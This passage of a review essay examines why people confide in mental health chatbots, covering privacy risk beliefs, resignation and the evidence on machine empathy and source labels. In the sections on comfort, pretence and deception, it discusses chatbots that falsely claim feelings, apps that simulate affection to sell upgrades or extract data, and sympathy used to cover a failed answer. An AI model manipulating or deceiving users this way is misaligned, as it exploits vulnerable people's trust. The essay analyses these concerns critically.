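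Stamatis and colleagues had records of how often people used Ash, which most studies of this kind lack. Ashamed users liked Ash more but didn't use it more. People who mentioned access had 64% more sessions than those who didn't. People who mentioned cost had 70% more, though they didn't rate Ash any higher. Ash was free at the time. In the calculus, a person with no affordable therapist has a large *B* even if she thinks the chatbot is mediocre.

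#### Privacy as a reason to use a chatbot

Some people choose a chatbot to protect their privacy. One Ash user had abruptly stopped therapy years earlier because she saw her former brother-in-law as she was leaving an appointment and was frightened that her secrets would get back to people she knew. In the KFF poll, 36% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately.

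Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, found something similar in Belgium. Among 73 students who had used chatbots for mental health support, 63% gave constant availability as a reason, 47% found it easier than talking to a real person, and 33% valued the anonymity. Of the 42 who were or had been in treatment, 35 had not told their therapist about the chatbot.

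These users want privacy from relatives, friends and sometimes therapists. A stranger at a software company may seem less threatening than a former brother-in-law because the stranger doesn't know anyone they know. The nurse's sister might tell their mother about the drinking, so confiding in her also has a *p* and an *L*. The calculus works only if it compares the risks of confiding in a chatbot with those of confiding in a person.

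People are much less willing to give up data when they would get only a better product in return. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that survey respondents refused to trade their emails, search histories or access to their devices for premium or personalised chatbot features, even when the offer was worth $200. But the offer was hypothetical, and some of the same people might well tell a chatbot about their marriage for nothing if they were desperate to talk at night.

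### What people believe about the risk

In August and September 2024, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who used chatbots such as ChatGPT for mental health support at least once a month (*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, 2025). The researchers kept the word "privacy" out of their recruitment materials to avoid attracting people unusually concerned about it. Even so, 13 of the 21 worried that employers, insurers or other outsiders might see their chats.

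Few of them knew much about what happens to a chat. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how companies store or use what they type, and 13 said they never read privacy policies. Seven believed that HIPAA or similar rules protected their conversations, although HIPAA rarely covers a chatbot that people use on their own. A student who couldn't afford counselling remembered signing confidentiality papers with her therapists, and assumed she had agreed to the same thing when she accepted ChatGPT's terms. A belief like hers lowers *p*, because she expects the law to stop her employer and everyone else from seeing her chats.

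Kwesi and colleagues conclude that users mistook the chatbots' human-like warmth for human-like accountability, as if a chatbot that sounds like a therapist also had a therapist's duties. This is plausible, but the people they quote mostly give other reasons. One man expected chatbots to follow health privacy law because the information was equally sensitive whoever received it. A young woman felt safer telling ChatGPT about traumatic experiences because it "isn't an actual person" and wouldn't judge her. Perceived empathy can encourage people to disclose more without making them believe that the company owes them secrecy.

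#### Intangible vulnerability

Some interviewees cared more about protecting their bank details than their feelings. One man said it had helped a little that ChatGPT had no financial information about him. Another, who used a chatbot called Pi, had concerns about his weight that he didn't want to burden his wife with. He thought hacking would be alarming if it exposed a credit card or his children's school, but anyone who got into his chats would be disappointed because his life was "nothing special".

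Kwesi and colleagues call this "intangible vulnerability". People know that an emotional disclosure is personal but struggle to imagine how anyone could use it against them, so they protect it less carefully than they would a card number. In the calculus, they underestimate *L* and perhaps *p*.

They probably do underestimate *L*. A bank can refund money stolen with a card, but nobody can make a colleague forget what he has read. The Vastaamo hacker also showed that criminals can demand money over therapy notes. But the man with the weight problem may have been right about *p*, because a thief can use a card number straight away but would have to work much harder to profit from a stranger's feelings about his body.

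One Replika user in the study did not make this mistake. She said that the deeper she went into her feelings, the less safe it felt, but she carried on because "the benefits outweigh the risks", which is the trade-off the privacy calculus describes.

#### Leaving out names

Ten of the 21 interviewees took some precaution. Most of them left out identifying details. One woman in her sixties or seventies asked the chatbot to tell a story about a 65-year-old woman in a book, then discussed her own problems as if they were the character's. The nurse took a similar precaution by not naming her hospital. These precautions help, but possibly less than people expect.

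Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, tested how much an outsider could work out about a user from a single conversation. They took 240 profiles from a national American health survey and had one AI model play each person in a chat with another model. They instructed the simulated user to treat personal information as private and not volunteer it. A separate model then read only the conversation and guessed 21 facts about the person, including age, occupation, region and severity of depression. It recovered between 33% and 41% of each profile. When it guessed, its first attempt was right 76.5% of the time. Short conversations revealed about as much as long ones.

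All but one of the 240 conversations revealed at least one sensitive fact about the user's mental health. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the conversations were about mental health and such disclosures were to be expected. The users were also simulated, and a model playing a 50-year-old electrician may give more hints than a real electrician would. However, Wang and colleagues found a similar amount of disclosure overall in real counselling transcripts, which makes the use of simulated users less of a concern.

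Recovering someone's age and occupation could easily identify her to someone who knows her, though not to a stranger. A manager who already suspected that one of his night nurses was drinking could recognize her from those details without her name.

#### Differences between users and non-users

An older survey suggests that people who have used mental health chatbots think harm is less likely than non-users do. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Mental Health Chatbots* (Chametka, Maqsood and Chiasson, 2023) compared 30 users with 150 non-users. The best-known mental health chatbots at the time, Woebot and Wysa, worked mainly from scripts.

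Users were more comfortable than non-users disclosing things to a chatbot, averaging 77 out of 105 against 68. They thought privacy and security harms were less likely, scoring 39.4 out of 60 against 42.1, and said they would take fewer precautions, 5.5 of the nine listed against 6.5. The differences are small, and the sample included few users. The paper also reports that non-users expected worse consequences, but its averages show the opposite, so that finding is best ignored.

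Like Ueda's survey, this one cannot show whether a lower *p* led people to use chatbots or came from using them. Users who conclude that a chatbot is safe because nothing bad has happened so far are relying on weak evidence, since a leak or a court order can expose conversations long after they have stopped thinking about them.

### Ignorance or resignation

People who take no precautions may not know the risks, or they may know them and think precautions are pointless. If the nurse doesn't know the risks, her *p* or *L* is too low. If she is resigned, she may think *p* is high but believe that companies already know everything about her, so one more message adds almost nothing.

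In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least weekly. One resigned user said that "if you're going to use my data anyway," she might as well use it to her own advantage. One of Kwesi's interviewees likewise said he couldn't stop data collection, so he "might as well jump on the bandwagon".

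If people confide in chatbots mainly because they don't know the risks, those who know more should be more careful, and telling users about the risks should change what they type. If people are mostly resigned to the risks, more information should make little difference.

Vecchione and colleagues' results favour resignation as the explanation. Participants who knew a lot about how chatbots handle data were not reliably more worried or more careful than those who knew little. But the study had only 18 participants, so it could easily have missed a real relationship. Some knowledgeable users also acted on what they knew. One used Claude almost exclusively for mental health, believing that Anthropic protected users' data better than OpenAI did.

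The best evidence for ignorance, or at least inattention, comes from an experiment with a privacy panel that pointed out sensitive details in users' messages. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) reports that without the panel, eight participants showed no sign of thinking about protecting sensitive information and shared most of the material they were working with. With the panel, everyone became aware of the sensitive details, and some began to remove or disguise them. Participants made little effort to protect details the panel hadn't flagged. They were doing set tasks, such as handling emails, so they may have found it easier to cut a name than someone describing a divorce would.

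*A Conditional Companion* (2026) is harder to interpret. Its participants, who had mental health disorders and used chatbots for support, did not bring up how companies use their data. The researchers recommend helping people understand the risks, which makes sense if the participants hadn't thought about them. But the participants may also have said nothing because they had already given up on privacy.

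Of the 21 people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed, eleven took no precautions, and five of these said trying would be pointless. Others trusted the company or saw no way the data could do harm. Five hoped their conversations would help improve AI for other people, and seven accepted that there might be some harm but cared more about feeling better now. Several gave more than one of these reasons.

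People can also become resigned to losing their privacy because they don't know how to protect it. One ChatGPT user assumed that anything she said about her mental health was probably sold and used to target her, so she did nothing to protect it. Another interviewee had found the ChatGPT setting that keeps messages out of training and turned it on, though she wasn't sure OpenAI would honour it. The first woman might have done the same if she had known about the setting.

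Some users would rather not think about the risk. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026) found that people with AI companions may deliberately avoid thinking about the company behind the chatbot, because being on guard spoils the intimacy they came for. A pop-up warning in the middle of a conversation might protect them but also make the conversation worse.

Vecchione and colleagues propose a third explanation, a "deficit of options". Their participants often knew the risks but had nobody else to talk to, or couldn't pay for therapy. One had asked BetterHelp for a lower price and still couldn't afford it. Warnings are not much use to these people because *B* stays high however well they understand *p* and *L*.

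This is convincing for the people it describes, but they may not be typical. In the KFF poll, 19% of those who used AI for health said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider, and 18% said it was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Far more (65%) wanted quick information or support. Among users under 30, however, 38% cited the lack of a provider or appointment.

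On this evidence, ignorance probably explains why many people skip easy precautions, but not why they confide in chatbots. None of Kwesi's interviewees wanted to stop using their chatbot, including those unsure what happened to their data. People in the panel experiment who learned what they were revealing edited their messages. Better information may therefore change what people tell a chatbot more than whether they use one.

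### The people these studies leave out

That conclusion has a serious weakness, because most of the evidence comes from people who already use chatbots. Kwesi and colleagues screened out anyone who had never used one for mental health, and Vecchione and colleagues required weekly use. Stamatis and colleagues surveyed people on a list of Ash users. Bernaerts and colleagues dropped 108 of the 181 students who had agreed to take part, because they had never used chatbots for this purpose.

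If 30 out of 100 people would never tell a chatbot a secret because they fear a leak, researchers who interviewed only the other 70 might find that everyone confides despite their worries and nobody wants to stop. They could report this accurately and still miss the 30 people put off by privacy concerns.

People like that occasionally appear in other research. *Behavior Emotion Therapy System and You*, a paper on the design of a chatbot for anxiety, quotes a participant who "would hesitate due to security reasons" and wanted to know where the chat data ends up. This person felt that a human might keep a secret, but a bot would do whatever it was programmed to do.

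Chametka and colleagues surveyed non-users, but 98% of them had never heard of any of the 24 mental health chatbots on the researchers' list, so fear of a data leak can't have kept them from using Woebot.

In *Chatbot-delivered mental health support*, Rackoff, Zhang and Newman (2025) report on a survey of 428 students at an American university in early 2024. Of these, 282 had neither received conventional treatment in the past year nor sought mental health support from a chatbot. Only 7% of the 282 gave privacy as a reason for not using a chatbot, while 26% doubted that it would help and 72% said they had no need. Among the 61 of them who probably had depression or an anxiety disorder, 16% cited privacy and 38% doubted that a chatbot would help.

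Of the same 61 students, 11% also gave privacy as a reason for not getting conventional treatment, not far below the 16% for chatbots. Privacy seems to have deterred a minority, and some of those students may have been reluctant to confide in anyone. But the students chose from a short list of reasons, and only about half of the full sample had ever used a chatbot for anything, so many of the others had probably never had to decide what they would be willing to tell one.

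## What people say machine empathy lacks

A retired bus driver whose wife has moved into a care home tells a chatbot late one evening that he still puts out two cups for tea. The chatbot gives a gentle, perceptive reply about how long habits last. The model runs on his own computer, so he isn't worried about who else might read the conversation. He may still feel that the reply lacks something he would get from his brother.

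Jake, the counselling client who expected no "real empathy" from AI, explained only that it isn't a real person. Cao and colleagues got fuller answers in the summer of 2025, when they asked their 21 American chatbot users what empathy meant in general and then what it meant from a chatbot.

### Five components of empathy

The participants named five components between them. "Yes" in the last column means at least some participants had found that component in a chatbot.

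| Component | What participants meant | Closest part of the three-part definition | Found in chatbots? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | Grasping someone's thoughts, situation and emotions accurately | Understanding | Yes |
| Resonating | Having emotions that match the other person's | Emotional sharing | No |
| Caring | Feeling real concern for the other person | Caring | No |
| Expressing | Showing empathy in words and tone, such as by validating feelings or not judging | None | Yes |
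| Helping | Acting to improve things, such as by giving practical advice or challenging an opinion | The wish to help, which is part of caring | Yes |

These users differed from the researchers' definition mainly on caring. They separated concern from help, so they could say that a chatbot helps without caring. Friends and family can also care without helping. The bus driver's brother, for example, might worry about him constantly but give him terrible advice about care home fees.

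In Cao and colleagues' study of 21 participants, most (defined as 12 to 15) said that resonating and caring separated human empathy from a chatbot's. Cao and colleagues change this to "almost all" (defined as 16 to 20) in their discussion, which doesn't match their results. Almost all participants described chatbot empathy as a programmed imitation. One man said a chatbot understands only "on a theoretical level" and can't have the experience itself.

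Participants still valued the chatbot's understanding. They judged it by signs such as remembering what they had said, asking good questions or recognising a feeling they hadn't mentioned. One man said a chatbot had worked out why he felt as he did without being told, which made him feel "seen and understood" and less alone.

People can also describe chatbots differently from how they experience them. A man who defined empathy partly as being invested in another person's feelings also said, apparently about a chatbot, "They were really invested in what I was talking about." He may have been speaking figuratively, or the chatbot may have seemed to care during the conversation, whatever he would have said about it afterwards.

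All 21 participants used chatbots for therapy or companionship and had felt some empathy from one. They liked chatbots and had little reason to criticize them, yet most still saw no shared feeling or concern. The study can't show how many people would say that chatbots understand, and some of the Lifeline respondents doubted even that.

### How the missing feeling affects disclosure

Chatbots' lack of feeling made some participants more willing to confide and others less. One man could tell ChatGPT embarrassing things because "it is a computer program" without genuine empathy. A young woman said she would be less open about her trauma if a chatbot seemed too fake or robotic. She had talked to one at length about her father's death, and it had remembered their earlier conversations and told her that her feelings made sense.

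Almost all the participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, and some had told it about grief or trauma. They linked this to the chatbot's understanding and to how it expressed empathy. These are self-reports, and sharing more could also make a chatbot's replies seem more empathic by giving it more to respond to. Cao and colleagues recommend experiments to test the link.

Most participants took no steps to protect their privacy in these conversations. A few avoided voice chats because they found they got carried away more easily when speaking. A few others assumed that the makers of an empathic chatbot would take more care over security. This assumption resembles the mistaken belief that health privacy law covers such chatbots.

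Cao and colleagues conclude that reminding users that a chatbot's empathy isn't human is unlikely to protect them, because users already know this and confide anyway. This is a good argument against relying on reminders alone, but seeming human did matter to some participants. One man thought an empathic chatbot makes people drop their guard because it "seems more human", and a young woman said the human element attracted her most. A reminder might have some effect on people like them, though it could also spoil the conversation.

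### Comfort at the wrong moment

A few participants, at most five, felt manipulated when a chatbot failed at a task and then sympathised with their frustration. One man said it was "skipping over the issue" by responding to his irritation instead of the error. A woman said the sympathy made her less open. These complaints were about failed tasks, not emotional support, but the bus driver could have a similar one. If he asked how to get his wife moved to a room with a window and received three sentences about how painful this must be, he might reasonably suspect that the sympathy was meant to hide the lack of an answer.

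Most participants wanted little or no empathy when they were looking up facts or working. One man valued a chatbot's sympathy when his father died, but didn't want it when he later asked for something quick in the same chat. A woman liked a chatbot to agree with her when she was venting, but thought it might be bad for her if it took her side against her husband. Another man worried that being told he was fine as he was would stop him improving.

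These complaints are all about the machine's judgement, such as knowing when to comfort, answer or disagree, rather than whether it has feelings. Better software could improve that judgement. Participants suggested settings to adjust the level of empathy or turn it off.

### Whether empathy requires feeling

One argument that machines can't empathise at all is short:

1. To empathise with someone, you must feel something that matches their emotion.
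2. Chatbots feel nothing.
3. Therefore chatbots cannot empathise.

In The Conversation's *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence*, a philosopher gives three criteria for genuine empathy, the first of which is having feelings that match the other person's. The Daily Californian's *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy* (2021) reports that Jodi Halpern, Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather applied a similar argument to health care before ChatGPT existed. They said that simulating empathy with AI is impossible because AI can't experience emotion, and immoral because patients in distress deserve human empathy. Chatbots can simulate empathy, so the first claim must mean that a simulation is never real empathy. The second claim depends on a further premise about what patients are owed.

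Medicine often defines empathy in a way that doesn't require feeling what the other person feels. *Clinician views on optimism and empathy in primary care consultations* quotes a professional society that defines it as correctly acknowledging another person's emotional state "without experiencing that state oneself". A chatbot might meet that definition. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* therefore objects that people who rule out AI because it can't feel are holding it to a stricter standard than health care normally uses.

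The point about consistency is fair, but it doesn't help the bus driver much. If he wants somebody to be sad with him, reading the medical definition won't change that.

The second premise is less disputed. In *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) defend the prospect of artificial empathy but accept that AI "reasonably does not feel anything" and may be incapable of emotional sharing. The argument depends on this premise, so it would not apply to a future system that did feel sorrow at what the bus driver wrote.

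### Pretence and deception

If a machine feels nothing, its warm words may be a kind of lie. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* calls an AI reply that appears to share an emotion "untruthful", however eloquent it is. The psychologist Anat Perry, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, told Nautilus that a chatbot claiming to feel someone's pain is "just faking it". *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) notes that people can regard fake emotion as manipulative in each other, and that the theorist Sherry Turkle strongly opposes machines that put on an emotional façade. Spelled out, the objection is:

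1. A reply such as "my heart aches for you" tells the reader that the writer feels something.
2. A chatbot feels nothing, so the reply is false.
3. It is wrong to comfort people by giving them a false impression that someone feels for them.
4. Therefore it is wrong to offer people a chatbot that writes such replies.

The objection applies only to what a chatbot writes about its own feelings. A company could train its model to avoid such claims while keeping many of its consoling remarks, such as "The evenings must be very quiet."

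The third premise also seems not to apply to people who know they are talking to an AI, as almost all of Cao's participants did. Justice Everywhere's *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked* describes a companion app as clearly deceptive if it simulates affection to sell a premium version or extract data, but as deceptive only in a weak sense, like any polite virtual assistant, if it is made in good faith. The essay describes the case of a user who deceives himself as harder to judge. One of Cao's participants described something close to this when he said that with AI "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" that it has empathy, because that is more comforting.

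Pruss (2026) argues that companies are wrong to tune chatbots to make users feel that someone cares about their concerns, even if every sensible user knows that a chatbot isn't a person. Pruss's reason is that some feelings, such as gratitude or a sense of not being alone, are fitting only as responses to another person, and they matter too much morally for anyone to produce them deliberately where they don't fit.

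This argument sets a high standard for the user's feelings. A widower who feels less alone with the radio on doesn't have a strictly fitting feeling either, and few people would blame the broadcaster for sounding friendly. Pruss could answer that the presenter is at least a person, and that a radio doesn't respond to what the widower says about his wife. Those differences are real, but they seem to be a reason for companies to tune chatbots carefully more than a reason to ban warmth.

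### Empathy as a signal

Perry has a different explanation of what is missing. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that another person's empathy changes what we expect of them, including how close we are and how committed they will be in future. Cheap, automated or outsourced empathy does this less well. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. People value empathy partly for what it tells them about the other person's closeness and future commitment.
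2. It can tell them this because it takes time, attention and emotional effort, which people don't spend on everyone.
3. A chatbot's sympathy costs it nothing, and anyone who types a similar message gets it.
4. Therefore a chatbot's sympathy tells the recipient nothing about closeness or commitment, and people have reason to value it less than the same words from a person.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the bus driver thinks there is a 20% chance that his neighbour would help him in an emergency. One evening the neighbour sits with him for an hour. If 60% of neighbours who would help in an emergency would do that, but only 5% of those who wouldn't, then the chance that this one would help is now

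(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 75%

Suppose instead that the neighbour had sent a beautiful message that an AI wrote in ten seconds. Sending it is so easy that perhaps 90% of helpful neighbours and 80% of unhelpful ones would do it. The same calculation puts the chance that the neighbour is helpful at 22%, so he learns almost nothing from the message. If the chatbot itself replies, he learns nothing about who would come.

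Unlike the argument from feeling, Perry's account explains why the bus driver could be disappointed to learn how the neighbour's message was written, even though the neighbour has feelings and may have meant every word. Perry (2026) reports, in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, that experiments varying the storyteller's and the responder's effort support this account. Perceived human effort strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support people reported.

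The signal argument also doesn't depend on whether machines feel anything. A chatbot that truly grieved for the bus driver, but could grieve just as easily for ten million other users, would still give him no evidence of a special bond. To give him that evidence, a machine would need limited attention and the ability to choose who gets it, which it could in principle have without feeling anything. However, Perry also holds the other view. In a lecture covered in The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), Perry said that AI lacks something fundamental when people need someone to share an emotion with them.

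The account fits friends and neighbours better than strangers. Most people who call a crisis line will never speak to the same volunteer again, so the volunteer's kindness is little guide to any future relationship. Yet among people put off by the idea of Lifeline using automation, by far the most common reason was wanting a real person. Callers may value the volunteer's effort in giving up an evening even when it predicts nothing, or they may simply want someone who can feel.

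#### Replies to Perry

Tagesson and Stenseke replied to an earlier, 2023 version of Perry's argument. They point out that a parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child believes in it, just as therapy can help people who distrust therapists. They also think attitudes to AI will change. In one experiment they cite, people who were led to believe an AI had a caring motive found it more empathic.

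The point about parents is sound, because empathy can have value that the recipient doesn't recognise. The experiment is less helpful, because the deception objection is that it's wrong to give people an unfounded belief that a machine cares.

Tagesson and Stenseke also doubt that empathy has to be scarce to mean anything. In a study by Hasson and colleagues, people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and were more likely to hug someone from another group. Tagesson and Stenseke argue that the person hugged would not think the hug less genuine if they found out the hugger believed this. They are probably right, but a hug still takes time and some courage, whatever the hugger believes about empathy.

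Their most interesting suggestion is a personalised AI that treats its own user as more important than anyone else and becomes more devoted as the relationship deepens. This might well make the bus driver feel special. But if the company gives every customer the same devotion, he receives it only because he is a customer. *Personal AI, deception, and the problem of emotional bubbles* adds that such systems learn to mirror the user's emotional language, so they can mislead users about where their apparent emotions come from as well as whether they have any.

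### The case for simulated empathy

Inzlicht, Cameron and two colleagues had disagreed for years about the value of empathy, but in their February 2024 paper, *In praise of empathic AI*, they agreed that artificial empathy could do good. They leave open whether a machine can really empathise and focus on how the recipient feels. They argue that human welfare could improve if expressions of empathy leave more people feeling understood and cared for.

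Some argue that people may be comforted by sympathy they know to be simulated, just as they can be moved by a television character they know to be fictional. They add that people often disclose more to a machine because they are less afraid of being judged. In a 2018 experiment by Ho and colleagues, people who disclosed something personal to a chatbot felt as good afterwards as those who disclosed it to a person.

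Human empathy also has faults. People tire of empathising, avoid it with strangers and give more of it to their own ethnic or religious group. They may break rules of fairness to benefit someone they feel for. Inzlicht and colleagues tested ChatGPT with prompts based on classic psychology experiments and found none of these faults. If the bus driver belongs to a group that his neighbours look down on, or has told the story of the two cups so often that his brother has stopped listening, a patient chatbot could be an improvement.

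The evidence for impartiality was thin, though, because it came from the researchers' own trials of a 2023 model, and a model that shows no bias in a few prompts may still be biased. Landes and Everett warn in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It* that cultural bias in training data could teach a narrow idea of good empathy.

Impartiality also has a drawback on Perry's account. A chatbot that gives everyone equal sympathy is fair, but its sympathy therefore signals nothing about any one person. Inzlicht and colleagues write that recipients may feel most cared for when they feel uniquely important, as if someone had willingly made the effort, and they call this an open empirical question.

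They also warn that people used to tireless sympathy might find their friends' more limited sympathy disappointing, and that people who let AI console others for them might get worse at doing it themselves. A chatbot that sympathises with everything, they add, could encourage someone who wants to exploit his partner. They call it "dishonest and manipulative" to deploy empathic AI without being honest about the source, so their praise is for chatbots whose users know they are talking to an AI.

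Inzlicht and Perry have since written a review with Desmond Ong and Amit Goldenberg, *AI-Generated Empathy*. It reports that people rate AI's language as more empathic than human writing, but rate a text as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it. So the two sides largely agree about the ratings. They differ more over what matters about empathy, which better ratings alone won't settle.

Landes and Everett accept that imitated empathy may be better than nothing for a lonely person, but they object to its widespread use. They think empathy would stop being a human virtue and a way of connecting, and become a product that technology companies sell to placate customers or save on staff. This worry would remain even if every user felt better. But people already pay therapists and carers for a service that includes empathy, and few think this has made empathy worthless. Landes and Everett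 would need to show that selling imitated empathy does more damage than selling a person's time. They would prefer to use AI to train human empathy, for instance through role-play, because any empathy a trainee gained would be real.

### Crowds and placebos

In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, Mark Thornton compares AI to a crowd guessing a cow's weight, to make its success seem more mundane and less dehumanising. On this view, people who prefer a chatbot's reply are choosing the combined efforts of many humans over the effort of one.

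One of Cao's participants described a similar process but considered it a defect. He said chatbots combine many people's experiences, and he didn't think the result could be "uniquely empathetic". Both views can be right, because averaging removes clumsy remarks but also anything that only the bus driver's brother would say, such as a joke about the teapot his wife always hated.

Thornton's second comparison is between empathic AI and placebos, treatments such as sugar pills that can make patients feel better without an active ingredient. Thornton argues that even clear benefits may not justify adopting empathic AI, just as the benefits of a placebo may not justify prescribing one. The usual objection to placebos is that a doctor has to mislead the patient for them to work, and patients need to be able to trust what doctors tell them.

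How well this applies to chatbots depends on what produces the comfort. The comparison is close if the bus driver feels better only while he half believes that something cares about him. But if he feels better because the reply helped him see that he isn't being foolish about the cups, it has an active ingredient, and nobody has to mislead him. Inzlicht and colleagues think people can benefit even from sympathy they know is simulated, which would be more like a placebo given openly.

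### Human professionals who don't feel it either

Doctors and nurses often show patients concern that they don't feel at that moment. The clinicians' interview study concludes that showing empathy without becoming emotionally invested is a necessary form of self-protection, and that clinicians shouldn't feel guilty about it. *The influence of personal and environmental factors on professionalism in medical education* describes Larson and Yao's model, which compares this with acting. In "surface acting", doctors adjust only what they show, while in "deep acting" their own emotions guide their behaviour, which may lead to a more substantial connection.

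If unfelt sympathy is fake, then a lot of good medical care includes fakery. And if a doctor whose mind is elsewhere can legitimately comfort a patient, people who object to AI support simply because chatbots feel nothing need another reason why a chatbot's comfort is worse.

Some people also object to performed empathy in humans. *Being kind in unkind spaces* reports that medical students complain about stock phrases and staged encounters in empathy training. It also describes a dispute among scholars over whether acting empathic eventually makes doctors more empathic or just teaches them to perform.

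In *Empathy in the Age of AI*, the paediatrician and bioethicist John Lantos argues that the decisive difference is the doctor's capacity to be moved. Nothing is at stake for an AI system, he argues, and it "cannot be moved", whereas a physician who could be moved but chooses detachment is failing. His answer treats detached doctors as a problem too, so it conflicts with the advice that they shouldn't feel guilty. Like the original argument, it depends on machines having no feelings. It is also unclear why a patient should be comforted by a capacity the doctor isn't using.

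*The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* offers another reason: patients can expect mutual recognition, in which doctor and patient each acknowledge the other as a person. It argues that honesty and respect for autonomy depend on this recognition, which even a detached doctor can give. The reason may matter less to someone who uses a chatbot because he doesn't want another person looking at him.

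The comparison with professionals weakens Perry's argument less than it weakens the argument from feeling. A nurse who acts out sympathy at the end of a twelve-hour shift may feel nothing, but she is using energy she has little of, and her patient can see that. Her effort is weaker evidence of closeness than a neighbour's would be, since she is paid to be there and does the same for other patients.

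## How the same reply is judged when it is labelled as AI

If chatbots lack a feeling or an effort that people value, the same reply should comfort people less when they think a chatbot wrote it. Psychologists test this by showing people identical replies and changing only who they say wrote them, which is called the source label.

Suppose a man writes that his daughter is getting married and hasn't invited him. He receives this reply: "I had a lump in my throat reading that. You've probably gone over the last few years again and again, looking for the moment it went wrong." A researcher tosses a coin to decide whether to tell him that another volunteer or an AI wrote it. He then rates how empathic the reply is. If a few hundred people do the same with their own troubles, and those told "AI" give clearly lower ratings on average, the difference must come from their beliefs about who wrote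 the replies.

This shows the effect of believing that a reply came from AI, but not whether AI writes better or worse replies than people do. To measure both, researchers need four groups, because they must vary the true author as well as the stated one. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind. Participants recorded a description of a difficult situation in their lives, and either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote a reply of similar length. The researchers then told each recipient, truthfully or not, that the reply came from a person or from Bing Chat. About 455 recipients rated how much the reply made them feel heard, from 1 to 7.

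A Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, uses their public data in an exercise. The figures below are estimates from the averages in the exercise's output.

| | Recipient told "human" | Recipient told "AI" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A human wrote the reply | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| An AI wrote the reply | 6.1 | 5.4 |

Within either column, the AI's replies score about 0.6 points higher than the human ones because of their wording. Within either row, the "AI" label lowers scores by about 0.7 points because of who readers believe wrote the reply. Desmond Ong and colleagues call these effects the "AI advantage" and the "AI penalty", as the Association for Psychological Science explains. They nearly cancel out when the labels are true, with human replies scoring 5.5 and AI replies 5.4.

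### Ratings without a label

In a blind comparison, raters don't know who wrote each reply, so an AI label can't affect their ratings. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, cite a pooled estimate of d = 0.55 in favour of AI for short empathic replies. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time. This is a clear advantage, though the human reply would still be rated higher about a third of the time.

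The estimate comes from Ong and colleagues' *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, which accompanies their review. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports it as 0.54, based on 19 separate results and using a version of d that corrects for small samples. Raters in that paper's own study also preferred AI replies, by 0.37 to 0.45 depending on the model.

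AI replies may do well partly because people respond to distress differently than AI does. In Yin's experiment, the human writers more often talked about their own experiences, while Bing Chat focused on emotional support and made fewer practical suggestions. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the gap between human and AI replies, since Shi and colleagues report that giving people an incentive to write better replies did not narrow it.

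Raters may prefer AI replies even to those of trained people. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared GPT-4's replies with those of volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. Raters who didn't know the source preferred the AI's reply 74% of the time. But the volunteers normally help people by telephone, where they can hear a caller's voice and ask questions, so a single written reply may understate their skill.

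Many blind comparisons in health care have weak measures. In the studies that *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) reviewed, raters included medical students and people standing in for patients, and most rated empathy with a single question. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (2026) reports that pooled data from 13 such studies favoured AI, but that many of the studies used unvalidated measures. It also notes that in one well-known comparison, the chatbot's replies were much longer than the doctors'. Longer replies might be rated higher for their length alone, though length can't explain Yin's result.

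### The effect of the label on recipients

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote every reply, so the studies cover only the bottom row of the table, but they included far more people than Yin did.

In the first study, the researchers told participants that they were paired with either an AI or another participant. Each person described a recent emotional experience and then waited 60 seconds, supposedly while their partner wrote a reply. Everyone received a reply from GPT-4, which the researchers had prompted to show understanding, emotional sharing and caring.

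People who believed that a human had answered rated the reply as more empathic. Zhao (2025) reports an effect size of d = 0.34 in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*. The difference was somewhat larger, at 0.43, for a measure of mutual warmth, energy and trust. Across the nine studies, people who believed the reply was human also reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones.

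One weakness is that these participants knew who their partner was before they wrote anything. Someone who expected an AI to answer might have written less about a painful experience, giving the model less to respond to and changing its reply. Yin's experiment avoids this problem because recipients learned the supposed source only when they came back to read the reply. They felt less heard when the reply was labelled as AI (d = 0.49).

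#### Understanding, sharing and caring

In a later study, Rubin and colleagues prompted the AI to write replies that stressed only one part of empathy. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that the label made almost no difference to how empathic replies seemed when they stressed understanding. Replies that stressed emotional sharing or caring seemed more empathic when people thought a human had written them.

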